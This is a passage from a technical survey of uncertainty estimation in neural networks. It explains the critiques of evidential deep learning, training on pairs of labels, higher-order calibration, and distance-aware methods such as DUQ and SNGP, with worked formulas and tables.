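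Amini and colleagues use a penalty that multiplies the size of the error by the total evidence, $2\nu+\alpha$. They could not reuse the penalty from classification because the KL divergence from a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined. Their penalty stays small for accurate predictions even when the evidence is high, but grows with the evidence for inaccurate ones. The engineer has to choose its weight, $\lambda$. The network is overconfident when $\lambda$ is zero and overestimates its uncertainty when $\lambda$ is high. Amini and colleagues name tuning this weight as one of the method's main limitations.

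"Deep Evidential Regression" introduced a method designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty without repeated runs or training on unfamiliar data. In a simple demonstration, a network was trained on noisy samples of the curve $y = x^3$ between −4 and 4 and tested between −6 and 6. Its epistemic estimate grew outside the training range, as intended. The paper then scaled the method up to estimate distances from photographs, using a network that computed the four outputs for every pixel.

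The first part of the loss does not determine how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. The Student-t distribution has three parameters, while the network has four outputs, so different outputs can describe the same distribution. In the example above, changing $\nu$ to 4 and $\beta$ to 8 gives the same Student-t distribution, but the aleatoric variance is now 4 and the epistemic variance 1. The division therefore depends on the penalty and on how training proceeds. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites a finding by Meinert and colleagues that the optimum of the objective is a degenerate distribution, which suggests that the method succeeds in practice because of how the optimisation happens to run.

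## Whether a network can learn its own ignorance from ordinary labels

The arbitrary split between noise and ignorance in evidential regression is one case of a general problem. Ordinary training data contain one label per input, and a single class label provides information only about the mean of a second-order distribution. A network's estimate of that distribution's spread must therefore come from another source, such as the penalty in the loss, the architecture or the course of training.

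### What a single label can reveal

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, illustrate the problem with coins. Suppose a network has to predict coin tosses from photographs of the coins. In one collection, every coin is fair. In another, half of the coins have two heads and half have two tails, but the network cannot tell from the photographs which is which. The best prediction is 50/50 for both collections. This uncertainty is entirely aleatoric for the fair coins but entirely epistemic for the trick coins, because a network that could tell the two-headed coins from the two-tailed ones would never be wrong. If the training set contains one toss per coin, about half of the tosses are heads in either case, so the labels do not distinguish the two collections.

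The same holds for any second-order distribution $Q$ over the class probabilities $p$. The probability that it gives to a single label $y$ is

$$P(y) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}[\,p_y\,]$$

which is the mean of $Q$. All distributions with the same mean therefore fit single labels equally well.

An engineer can get around this by assuming that similar inputs have similar class probabilities, since their labels then act like repeated tosses of one coin. The trick coins violate this assumption because coins that look the same have opposite biases. Johnson and colleagues cite a proof that, without assumptions about the true probabilities, one label per input is generally not enough to determine how close a model's predictions are to those probabilities.

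Knowing the form of the noise can also help. A count that follows a Poisson distribution with a fixed rate has a variance equal to its mean. If the rate varies between cases, the variance of the counts exceeds their mean by the variance of the rate, so one count per case is enough to reveal the spread. *Second Order Calibration* (2015) uses such knowledge to estimate how far true values vary around a prediction, with click-through rates as its example, and names the need for a known noise model as an important limitation. One coin toss per case can't reveal a spread in this way, because the toss's distribution has only one parameter, the chance of heads.

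### How the loss sets the amount of evidence

If the labels do not determine the spread, the loss function has to. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, divide the losses in use into two types. An inner loss first averages the class probabilities over $Q$ and then scores the average. An outer loss scores each possible set of class probabilities and then averages the scores:

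$$L_{\text{inner}} = L\big(y,\ \mathbb{E}_Q[p]\big), \qquad L_{\text{outer}} = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[L(y, p)\big]$$

An inner loss depends only on the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, so it leaves the total evidence free, just as ordinary cross-entropy does.

An outer loss does depend on the spread, but it is lowest when there is none. The usual losses are convex in $p$, and for a convex function the average of the values is never below the value at the average (Jensen's inequality):

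$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[L(y, p)\big] \ \ge\ L\big(y,\ \mathbb{E}_Q[p]\big)$$

Replacing $Q$ with a single point at its mean therefore never raises the loss and usually lowers it. Jürgens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network can minimise an outer loss by concentrating its output on single points. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is then zero.

The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues is an outer loss, and its variance term makes the effect visible. For two classes and a mean prediction of 50/50, the loss is the same whichever label occurs:

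$$L = 0.5 + \frac{0.5}{\alpha_0 + 1}$$

The loss equals 0.667 when the concentrations total 2, 0.524 when they total 20 and 0.502 when they total 200. More evidence always lowers the loss, even though the prediction stays the same. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so the incentive to add evidence is as strong after ten coin tosses as after ten million.

Most evidential methods prevent this runaway growth with a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that penalises evidence. The regularizer then determines where the growth stops. Shen, Ryu and colleagues worked out the exact stopping point for several common losses in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* Suppose the loss is the averaged cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet distribution. With unlimited data and a sufficiently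 flexible network, the best concentrations are

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{q_k}{\lambda}$$

where $q_k$ is the true probability of class $k$. For a fair coin, the formula gives the following values (entropies in nats).

| Weight $\lambda$ | Concentrations | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.553 | 0.140 |
| 0.1 | (6, 6) | 0.653 | 0.040 |
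| 0.01 | (51, 51) | 0.688 | 0.005 |

Both columns should be constant, because the true entropy of the toss is 0.693 and, with unlimited data, there is nothing left to learn about the coin. But both estimates depend on a number that the engineer chose before training.

Shen and colleagues also show that the losses of reverse prior networks and posterior networks lead to the same kind of target. This holds even though the evidence formula of posterior networks contains the number of training examples. The encoder can stretch or shrink the feature space, which changes the density and can cancel the effect of having more examples.

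Their analysis of the squared-error method covers a version that penalises all evidence, whereas Sensoy and colleagues penalise only evidence for wrong classes. Their original penalty raises vacuity where classes overlap. For a fair coin, with the penalty at its full weight of 1, the total loss is lowest at concentrations of about (1.12, 1.12), which gives a vacuity of 0.89 even after training on a million tosses. When an input always has the same label, however, the penalty is zero at the best output and the evidence can grow without limit.

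### The objection to evidential regression

The loss in deep evidential regression is an inner loss, because it averages over all possible means and variances before scoring the answer. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, examined what happens when different outputs describe the same Student-t distribution. All rows below have $\alpha = 2$, the same predicted value and the same squared width, $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$, so they all assign the same likelihood to any given answer.

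| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Squared width | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total evidence in the penalty, $2\nu+\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.02 |

The total variance is 2 in every row, but the epistemic share rises from 50% to 99%. All rows fit the data equally well, so only the penalty separates them. It grows with the total evidence in the last column and is smallest when $\nu$ is close to zero. If training reached the exact minimum, the method would attribute nearly all uncertainty to ignorance for any dataset.

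In practice, training stops before that point, and the epistemic estimate often looks sensible. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues repeated the $y = x^3$ demonstration of Amini and colleagues with 50 networks, each with different random starting weights. They used 1,000 training points with a noise standard deviation of 3. Large errors early in training quickly lowered $\nu$, and the errors in the first few passes through the data largely determined its final value. The epistemic estimate therefore reflects how slowly the network learned the curve at each point. Meinert and colleagues call the method a heuristic and conclude that only relative changes in its epistemic estimate are meaningful.

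The aleatoric estimate was also wrong, peaking at about 0.7 although the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, so Meinert and colleagues propose using that width to estimate noise and $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ to indicate ignorance. They also found that strong noise in one region inflates the epistemic estimate there, because noisy answers cause large errors. Dividing each error by the predicted width before applying the penalty reduces this effect.

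### Simulations with a known answer

Testing whether a reported spread is correct requires a correct one to compare it with. Jürgens and colleagues define this reference by drawing many new training sets of the same size from the same source and training an ordinary network on each. The networks' predictions for a given input form the reference distribution, and its spread shows how much the prediction depends on the particular training data.

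Their main simulation has one input $x$ and two classes. The true probability of the first class is $0.5 + 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, and the training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, so the probability varies between 0.5 and 0.9. The labels are so noisy that a network needs many of them to estimate the curve precisely. Jürgens and colleagues trained 100 ordinary networks to produce the reference and compared it with small evidential networks trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples.

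With an outer loss and no regularizer, the evidential network's uncertainty band was extremely narrow, close to the single point that the theorem predicts. The concentrations were still growing at the end of longer runs of up to 15,000 passes through the data. A regularizer with a weight of 0.01 widened the band, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data. With an inner loss, different runs on the same data gave very different concentrations. Jürgens and colleagues then tried regularizer weights from 0 to 0.5, and none brought the evidential distributions close to the reference.

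They compare the regularizer to an uncertainty budget. Its weight fixes the total epistemic uncertainty for the training examples, and the network can only distribute that total among them. The right total depends on how large and noisy the dataset is, but the engineer chooses the weight without taking either into account.

Jürgens and colleagues do not regard the reference distribution as the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the architecture and the training algorithm. A network too simple to fit the curve would make nearly the same mistake after every retraining, so the reference distribution would be narrow around a wrong answer. Comparing evidential learning with this reference is still fair, because researchers often propose it as a replacement that needs less computation than ensembles and Bayesian networks, which also measure variation between plausible models.

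Shen and colleagues ran a simpler test that needs no reference. Epistemic uncertainty about familiar inputs should shrink as the training set grows, so they trained several evidential methods on larger and larger sets and measured accuracy and average mutual information on held-out data. Accuracy rose, but mutual information stayed almost constant, as their formula predicts. They also confirmed that the aleatoric estimate changes with $\lambda$. Bengs and colleagues had already reported that evidential uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs of that result, which treat the entropy of a single-point distribution as zero instead of minus infinity, but their own derivation supports the conclusion.

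### Replies to the critics

Many applications need uncertainty scores only to rank inputs. A detector of unfamiliar inputs works if it scores them higher than familiar ones, even if the scores don't measure the amount of uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains why evidential methods do well on such tasks, and suggest the scores may act as estimates of how dense the training data are in feature space.

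Shen and colleagues accept evidential networks as efficient detectors of out-of-distribution inputs. They point out that the total evidence plays the same role as the energy score, which other detectors compute from a classifier's logits without a Dirichlet distribution. In their tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, detection always improved as they lowered the weight $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.0001. A lower weight raises the evidence target for familiar inputs, which widens the gap to unfamiliar ones. It also raises the certainty the network outputs for familiar inputs, even though the network has learned nothing more about them, so the setting that ranks inputs best does not give a correct amount of uncertainty.

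Even the ranking has limits, because the score can hardly separate a familiar but noisy input from an unfamiliar one if the penalty leaves the noisy input with a vacuity of 0.89. Shen and colleagues also obtained better rankings from evidential networks that learned from many models instead of from labels alone. Their method, bootstrap distillation, trains separate networks on random subsets of the training data and then trains one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This network and one distilled from an ordinary ensemble outperformed the standard evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at selective prediction, most clearly on CIFAR-100. The bootstrap version's epistemic estimate also behaved correctly. The extra networks are needed only during training.

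Other researchers have tried to repair the training process. Pandey and colleagues report that an evidential network with ReLU evidence and the squared-error loss reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, nearly 40 percentage points below a softmax classifier. They attribute this to examples without evidence, which produce no gradient. In a test with only four training digits, the evidential network learned two and then stopped, because it assigned zero evidence to the other two. Their new regularizer adds the following term whenever the logit $z_y$ of the correct class is negative:

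$$L_{\text{cor}} = -\frac{K}{\alpha_0}\, z_y$$

The vacuity $K/\alpha_0$ sets the strength of the correction, so the push towards the correct class is strongest when there is no evidence and weakens as evidence accumulates. This lets the network learn from examples from which it would otherwise learn nothing, but it does not determine how much evidence is appropriate. Pandey and colleagues describe their work as orthogonal to the debate about whether evidential uncertainty is reliable.

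A third response is to test the reported distributions directly. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a criterion called epistemic calibration for problems with two classes. One groups all inputs for which the model reports the same second-order distribution $\Psi$ and compares the frequency of the positive class in that group with the mean of $\Psi$:

$$P\big(Y = 1 \mid \Pi(X) = \Psi\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Psi}[\phi]$$

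Here $\Pi(X)$ is the distribution that the model reports for input $X$. The criterion is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose the reported distribution has a mean of 70% for each of many inputs, but is wide for half of them and narrow for the other half. If the positive class occurs in 60% of the inputs with wide distributions and 80% of those with narrow ones, the model passes the ordinary test but fails Hoarau's. In Hoarau's experiments, methods with similar accuracy differed substantially on this criterion.

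The criterion needs only ordinary labels, so it can detect a second-order distribution with the wrong mean, but not one with the right mean and the wrong width. For fair coins, a model passes whether its distribution represents total ignorance or certainty that the probability is 50%, because the mean is 50% in both cases, which matches the frequency of heads. Hoarau also states the condition in terms of variance, requiring the reported variance to equal the average squared distance between the probabilities in $\Psi$ and the frequency in the group. This version has the same limitation, because widening $\Psi$ around the same mean increases both quantities equally.

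### Training on pairs of answers

A second toss of each coin provides the missing information. If a coin has probability $p$ of landing heads, two independent tosses are both heads with probability $p^2$. Averaged over a collection of coins, this gives

$$P(\text{heads, heads}) = \mathbb{E}[p^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(p)$$

so the variance of the true probabilities is the amount by which double heads exceed the square of single heads. The next table compares the two collections from the start of this section with a third, in which every bias is equally common.

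| Collection | Heads in one toss | Two heads | One of each | Two tails | Variance of $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coins fair | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Every bias equally common | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Half two-headed, half two-tailed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Johnson and colleagues turned this into a training method. Each training input comes with two independent answers, for example labels from two people, and the network learns to predict the pair with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For ten classes, the softmax head has 100 outputs instead of ten, one for each combination. The network's epistemic variance for an answer $y$ then follows from two of its own predictions:

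$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big[\,p(y \mid \text{first answer was } y) - p(y)\,\big]$$

Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student who copies a neighbour's answer. Copying doesn't help a student who already knows the material, so a student who improves by copying didn't fully know it. For the fair coins, a first toss of heads leaves the prediction for the second at 50%, so $V$ is zero. For the trick coins, it raises the prediction to 100%, so $V = 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, the variance in the last row of the table.

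A network with calibrated predictions for pairs is provably also second-order calibrated. Among inputs that the network treats alike, its prediction equals the average true probability, and its variance estimate $V$ equals the variance of the true probabilities around that average. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the distribution of the true probabilities. It also limits how often the prediction is far from an input's true probability. For example, if the network predicts 50% heads with a variance estimate of at most 0.0005 for a group of coins, at least 95% of those coins have a true probability within 0.1 of 50%.

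For their main experiment, Johnson and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, in which at least 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The share of people who chose a label serves as its true probability. The network must predict these shares, and its reported variance should match its actual squared error. A harder version adds classes and scrambles the centre of each image. The table's figures are summed over the classes and averaged over the images.

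| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported variance, harder version | Actual squared error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary backbone | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP backbone | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

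The evidential network understated its error by a factor of eight and had the lowest accuracy, at 88.5% against 93% to 95% for the others. The ensemble predicted well, but its reported variance did not change when its actual error nearly tripled. Its members all failed on the scrambled images in a similar way, so their predictions still agreed. Training on pairs of labels can reveal this kind of ignorance, but retraining the network cannot. The other methods trained on the same two labels per image as separate examples, so the advantage of pairs came from keeping the labels together rather than from having more labels.

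The guarantee depends on calibrated pair predictions, which real networks achieve only approximately. On the small image dataset, some estimated variances were negative, which is impossible for a calibrated model, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this. They had similar trouble with a small language model that made statements about the digits of pi. They measured its confidence in a statement by dividing the probability it gave the statement by the probability it gave after first seeing the same statement. This ratio should never exceed 1, but for a few malformed statements it reached 10,000 or more. Filtering by the ratio still let through more answers, with fewer false ones, than filtering by the statement's probability.

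### Several answers and higher-order calibration

Pairs of labels determine the variance of the true probabilities, but not the full shape of their distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to a $k$-snapshot, a set of any number $k$ of independent labels for the same input. A predictor is higher-order calibrated if its second-order distribution matches the distribution of true class probabilities among all inputs that receive the same output.

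In one example, a model gives a 50% chance that an X-ray shows a bone that needs a cast. Either the scans that get this prediction are truly ambiguous, or they are a mixture of clear cases that the model cannot tell apart. Two doctors independently reading the same scan would disagree half of the time in the first situation and never in the second.

When a network is higher-order calibrated, its expected entropy, the aleatoric part of its uncertainty, equals the true label entropy averaged over the inputs it treats as the same. Its mutual information, the epistemic part, measures how much the true label probabilities differ among those inputs. A network can therefore have epistemic uncertainty even with unlimited data, if it groups together inputs with different label probabilities.

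Two labels per input are enough to estimate some measures of uncertainty. In a two-class problem where one class has probability $p$, noise can be measured by $4p(1-p)$ instead of entropy. This is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Two independent labels for the same input differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the average noise in a group of inputs is twice the rate of disagreement. Entropy is not a polynomial in $p$, and estimating it accurately takes more labels.

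Ahdritz and colleagues also describe a post-hoc version, which sorts a separate set of inputs into bins according to the classifier's output, collects $k$ labels for each input and stores the proportions of each label. For a new input, the stored proportions from its bin form the second-order distribution. They tested this on a classifier trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with one label each. They took the $k$ labels per image from half of CIFAR-10H and binned the images by top class and by ten ranges of confidence, using all ten classes. The error of the aleatoric estimate fell as $k$ increased, and using more than two labels gave a clear gain. Images with mostly epistemic uncertainty showed objects from odd angles or in tight close-up, but people recognised them easily. Images with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were largely poor or ambiguous, and people disagreed on their labels.

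With few labels per input, the stored proportions exaggerate the spread of the true probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) gives the example of a bin in which every input has a true probability of 1/2. The average of two labels is then 0, 1/2 or 1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so a predictor that reproduces these proportions perfectly still reports a spread when there is none. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the remaining error is at most the number of classes divided by $2\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of labels per input. For two classes, this bound is 0.71 with two labels and 0.1 with a hundred. The variance formula for pairs avoids this problem because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

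More labels per input also mean more possible snapshots to learn. With ten classes, there are 55 possible snapshots of two labels but 92,378 of ten, and the calibration data the theory requires grows accordingly. The labels must also be independent, because if all annotators misread an image in the same way, their agreement looks like certainty.

When several labels are available for each input, separating reducible uncertainty from inherent ambiguity can guide decisions. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* applies higher-order predictors to systems in which a cheap model can pass a query to a more expensive model or a human expert. Passing the query on makes sense when the uncertainty is reducible, but is wasteful when the query is inherently ambiguous.

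Many datasets cannot provide a second label for the same input. Ahdritz and colleagues note that a health outcome, for example, occurs only once per patient. The guarantees also hold only on average over inputs from the same source as the training data, and they leave how to detect out-of-distribution inputs as an open question. A network trained on pairs of labels for cats and dogs has no labels for birds, so its estimate for a bird again depends on how its features represent unfamiliar inputs.

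## Networks built to keep track of distance from the training data

A classifier trained in the ordinary way on cats and dogs may give a bird the same features as a cat or dog. Several methods therefore constrain the backbone to roughly preserve distances between inputs, and replace the final layer with one that is less confident the farther an input's features are from those of the training data.

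### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. The DUQ paper by van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, explains it with a small example. Each input has two measurements, both usually between −3 and 3, and the label depends only on the sign of the first, apart from occasional noise. The best classifier ignores the second measurement, so it can give the input (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), although no training example had a second measurement near 1,000.

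Whether the classifier is wrong to ignore the second measurement depends on what it measures. A doctor would want to know about an abnormal blood value, but the classifier would be right to ignore the temperature on a distant planet. The labels do not determine which differences between inputs are important, so a method that preserves distances has to assume which ones are.

Collapse can also make classification easier, because a class is simple to separate when its varied examples all have similar features. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained an unconstrained network to separate two clouds of points in a plane. The network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, where a point far from both clouds overlapped with one of the classes.

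The final layer causes a second problem. As Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, an ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far the features are from the decision boundary, not from the training data. They tested fixes for both problems on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points. The network stayed confident far from the crescents when they only constrained the backbone or only replaced the final layer. SNGP, which combines the two changes, lowered the confidence there.

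Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for tracking distance. If nothing is known about the labels of unfamiliar inputs, equal probabilities for all $K$ classes give the smallest loss in the worst case. Write $\pi(x)$ for the probability that $x$ belongs to the training domain. The best prediction is then

$$p(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\, p_{\text{familiar}}(y \mid x) + \big(1-\pi(x)\big)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

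With two classes, a prediction of 90% falls to 70% when $\pi(x)$ is one half. Estimating $\pi(x)$ requires a measure of how far $x$ is from the training data. However, the worst case can be too pessimistic. For example, if a network was trained on other kinds of trucks, it is reasonable for it to give "truck" a higher probability than other classes on its first pickup truck.

### A lower and an upper bound

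The bi-Lipschitz condition limits how much the backbone $h$ may change the distance between any two inputs:

$$L_1\,\|x-x'\| \ \le\ \|h(x)-h(x')\| \ \le\ L_2\,\|x-x'\|, \qquad 0 < L_1 < L_2$$

If $L_1 = 0.5$ and $L_2 = 2$, two inputs 10 apart must have features between 5 and 20 apart. The lower bound prevents feature collapse, because different inputs cannot share the same features. The upper bound keeps small, meaningless changes, such as faint noise in the pixels, from moving the features far, but it does not prevent collapse, because a network that gives every input the same features satisfies it.

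### The gradient penalty

DUQ encourages both properties by adding a term to the loss. The network computes a score $K_c$ for each class $c$, and the penalty acts on the gradient of their sum with respect to the input, which measures how fast the scores change as the input changes:

$$\lambda\Big[\,\big\|\nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c\big\|^2 - 1\Big]^2$$

The penalty grows as the squared length of the gradient moves away from 1 in either direction. A one-sided version, which penalises only values above 1, left regions of high confidence far from the two moons. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the two-sided penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927, while an ordinary softmax network reached 0.906. The benefit was smaller on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar inputs. A penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.05 raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955, but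 a weight of 1 lowered it to 0.934.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind the penalty is incomplete. The scores can still stay constant in every direction perpendicular to the gradient, so collapse remains mathematically possible. The case for the penalty therefore rests on experiments.

The penalty also slows training, because it requires differentiating the gradient itself. DUQ is also harder to train on larger tasks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until the researchers replaced the penalty with spectral normalization and carefully tuned the other settings. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) also report that DUQ failed to converge on CIFAR-100, but they attribute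 this to the class centres, which become noisy when there are many classes with few images each.

### Spectral normalization

SNGP and DUE instead limit how much each layer can stretch distances. They use residual networks, whose blocks add a correction $g$ to their input, so that $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ multiplies any distance by at most $\alpha$, with $\alpha$ below 1, the triangle inequality gives

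$$(1-\alpha)\,\|x-x'\| \ \le\ \|h(x)-h(x')\| \ \le\ (1+\alpha)\,\|x-x'\|$$

Different inputs stay apart because the block passes on a copy of $x$ and the correction is too weak to cancel the difference between them. The bounds multiply across blocks. After ten blocks with $\alpha = 0.1$, a distance is between 0.35 and 2.6 times its original size. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the range is 0.001 to 58 times, so the guarantee is weak.

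The most that a weight matrix $W$ can stretch a vector is its spectral norm, or largest singular value. Calculating this number exactly at every training step would take too long, so SNGP estimates it by power iteration. The algorithm multiplies a vector by $W$ and then by its transpose, and rescales the result to length one. Repeating this turns the vector towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. Because the weights change only slightly between training steps, one iteration per batch can be enough, and *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes SNGP in this form. If the estimate $\hat\lambda$ exceeds a chosen limit $c$, the algorithm then shrinks the whole matrix:

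$$W \leftarrow \frac{c}{\hat\lambda}\,W$$

With $\hat\lambda = 12$ and $c = 3$, for example, it divides all the weights by 4.

In practice, $c$ is often too high for the proof to apply. For DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues used $c = 3$, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The lower bound $1-\alpha$ is positive only when $\alpha$ is below 1, so a limit of 3 does not guarantee that inputs stay apart. Liu and colleagues defend loose limits because a strict limit pushes every block towards copying its input, which reduces what the network can learn. They also argue that distances cannot be preserved exactly when the features have fewer dimensions than the image.

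Other parts of the network also weaken the bound. Batch normalization layers, which rescale the features during training, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12. SNGP leaves these layers unconstrained, whereas DUE normalizes them. Layers that reduce an image's resolution do not satisfy the lower bound, and neither method fixes this.

One stricter design, the reversible network, can reconstruct its input from its features, so it cannot give different inputs the same features. Reversible networks need much more memory, however, and van Amersfoort and colleagues could not get good accuracy and uncertainty estimates when they tried them with DUQ on larger images. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds both bounds on sensitivity into the network's formula and combines this network with DUQ's output layer, replacing the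 gradient penalty.

### DUQ: distance to class centres

DUQ's output layer compares the features $f(x)$ with a learned centre $e_c$ for each class:

$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\,\|W_c f(x) - e_c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of components in a centre, and the matrix $W_c$ lets each class ignore different features. The length scale $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the value used for CIFAR-10, a mean squared difference of 0.01 gives a score of 0.61, one of 0.04 gives 0.14 and one of 0.09 gives 0.01. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) writes the uncertainty as 1 minus that score. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores need not sum to one, so an image of a bird can score low for both cat and dog.

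The loss treats each score as the answer to a separate yes-or-no question, whether the input belongs to class $c$:

$$L = -\sum_c \Big[y_c \ln K_c + (1-y_c)\ln(1-K_c)\Big]$$

It pulls the features towards the centre of the correct class and pushes them away from the others. The centres themselves do not follow the gradient. Each one is a running mean of the transformed features of its class. After every batch, DUQ updates a running count $N_c$ and a running sum $m_c$ and divides one by the other:

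$$N_c \leftarrow \gamma N_c + (1-\gamma)\,n_c, \qquad m_c \leftarrow \gamma m_c + (1-\gamma)\sum_{i \in c} W_c f(x_i), \qquad e_c = \frac{m_c}{N_c}$$

The sum runs over the $n_c$ examples of class $c$ in the batch. With $\gamma$ at 0.999, a typical batch contributes only about a thousandth of the new mean, so the centres move slowly. This solved the instability of the centres that had made earlier networks of this type hard to train.

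DUQ gives one score for both kinds of uncertainty. An unfamiliar input scores low because it is far from every centre. An ambiguous input can also score low if the network places two centres close together and maps the input between them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say they have no formal way to distinguish these cases. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, presents DUQ as a method for epistemic uncertainty, which is too narrow a description when classes overlap.

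### SNGP: a variance that shrinks the logits

SNGP replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples and attaches a variance to each prediction. SNGP measures similarity by the distance between features:

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|h(x)-h(x')\|^2\right)$$

The simplest case has one training example with a noise-free answer and a variance of 1 before training. The variance at a new input is then $1-k^2$. It is 0 at the training example, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3.

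An exact Gaussian process needs the similarity between every pair of training examples, and its computation grows with the cube of their number. SNGP avoids this with random Fourier features, which pass $h(x)$ through $D$ cosine functions:

$$\Phi(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2 s^2}{D}}\,\cos\big(W h(x) + b\big)$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ contain fixed random numbers, and $s$ sets the overall scale of the variance. The inner product of $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x')$ approximates $s^2 k(x,x')$, so the Gaussian process becomes a linear model with the logit $\Phi(x)^\top\beta$. Standard training adjusts $\beta$ and the backbone together.

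The variance comes from a Laplace approximation, which represents the uncertainty about $\beta$ by a normal distribution around its trained value. For two classes, the covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of this distribution and the variance of the logit are

$$\hat\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top, \qquad \text{var}(x) = \Phi(x)^\top\,\hat\Sigma\,\Phi(x)$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction for training example $i$, and $\tau$ keeps the variance finite where there are no data. Each example reduces the variance for inputs with similar $\Phi$. An example with a prediction of 50% counts about 25 times as much as one with a prediction of 99%, because of the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$. In the 2022 version, SNGP adds up these contributions during the last pass through the training data. The original paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance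 Awareness* (2020), updates the matrix after every batch.

At test time, the variance shrinks the logit before the usual conversion into a probability:

$$p = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\text{logit}(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\text{var}(x)}}\right)$$

This formula approximates the average probability over the normal distribution of logits. The next table applies it to a logit of 3.

| Variance | Divisor | Shrunken logit | Probability |
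|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 2.54 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 6.35 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The probability approaches 50% but never crosses it, so the variance does not change the predicted class. The same is true with more than two classes if they all have the same variance, as in the version that *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* describes.

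The final probability mixes both kinds of uncertainty. An unfamiliar input with a logit of 3 and a variance of 10 has a probability of 0.79, and so does a familiar but noisy input with a logit of 1.35 and no variance. To tell them apart, an engineer has to look at the variance before the formula combines it with the logit. Even the variance covers only part of the epistemic uncertainty, because it measures uncertainty about the last layer's weights and treats the backbone as fixed.

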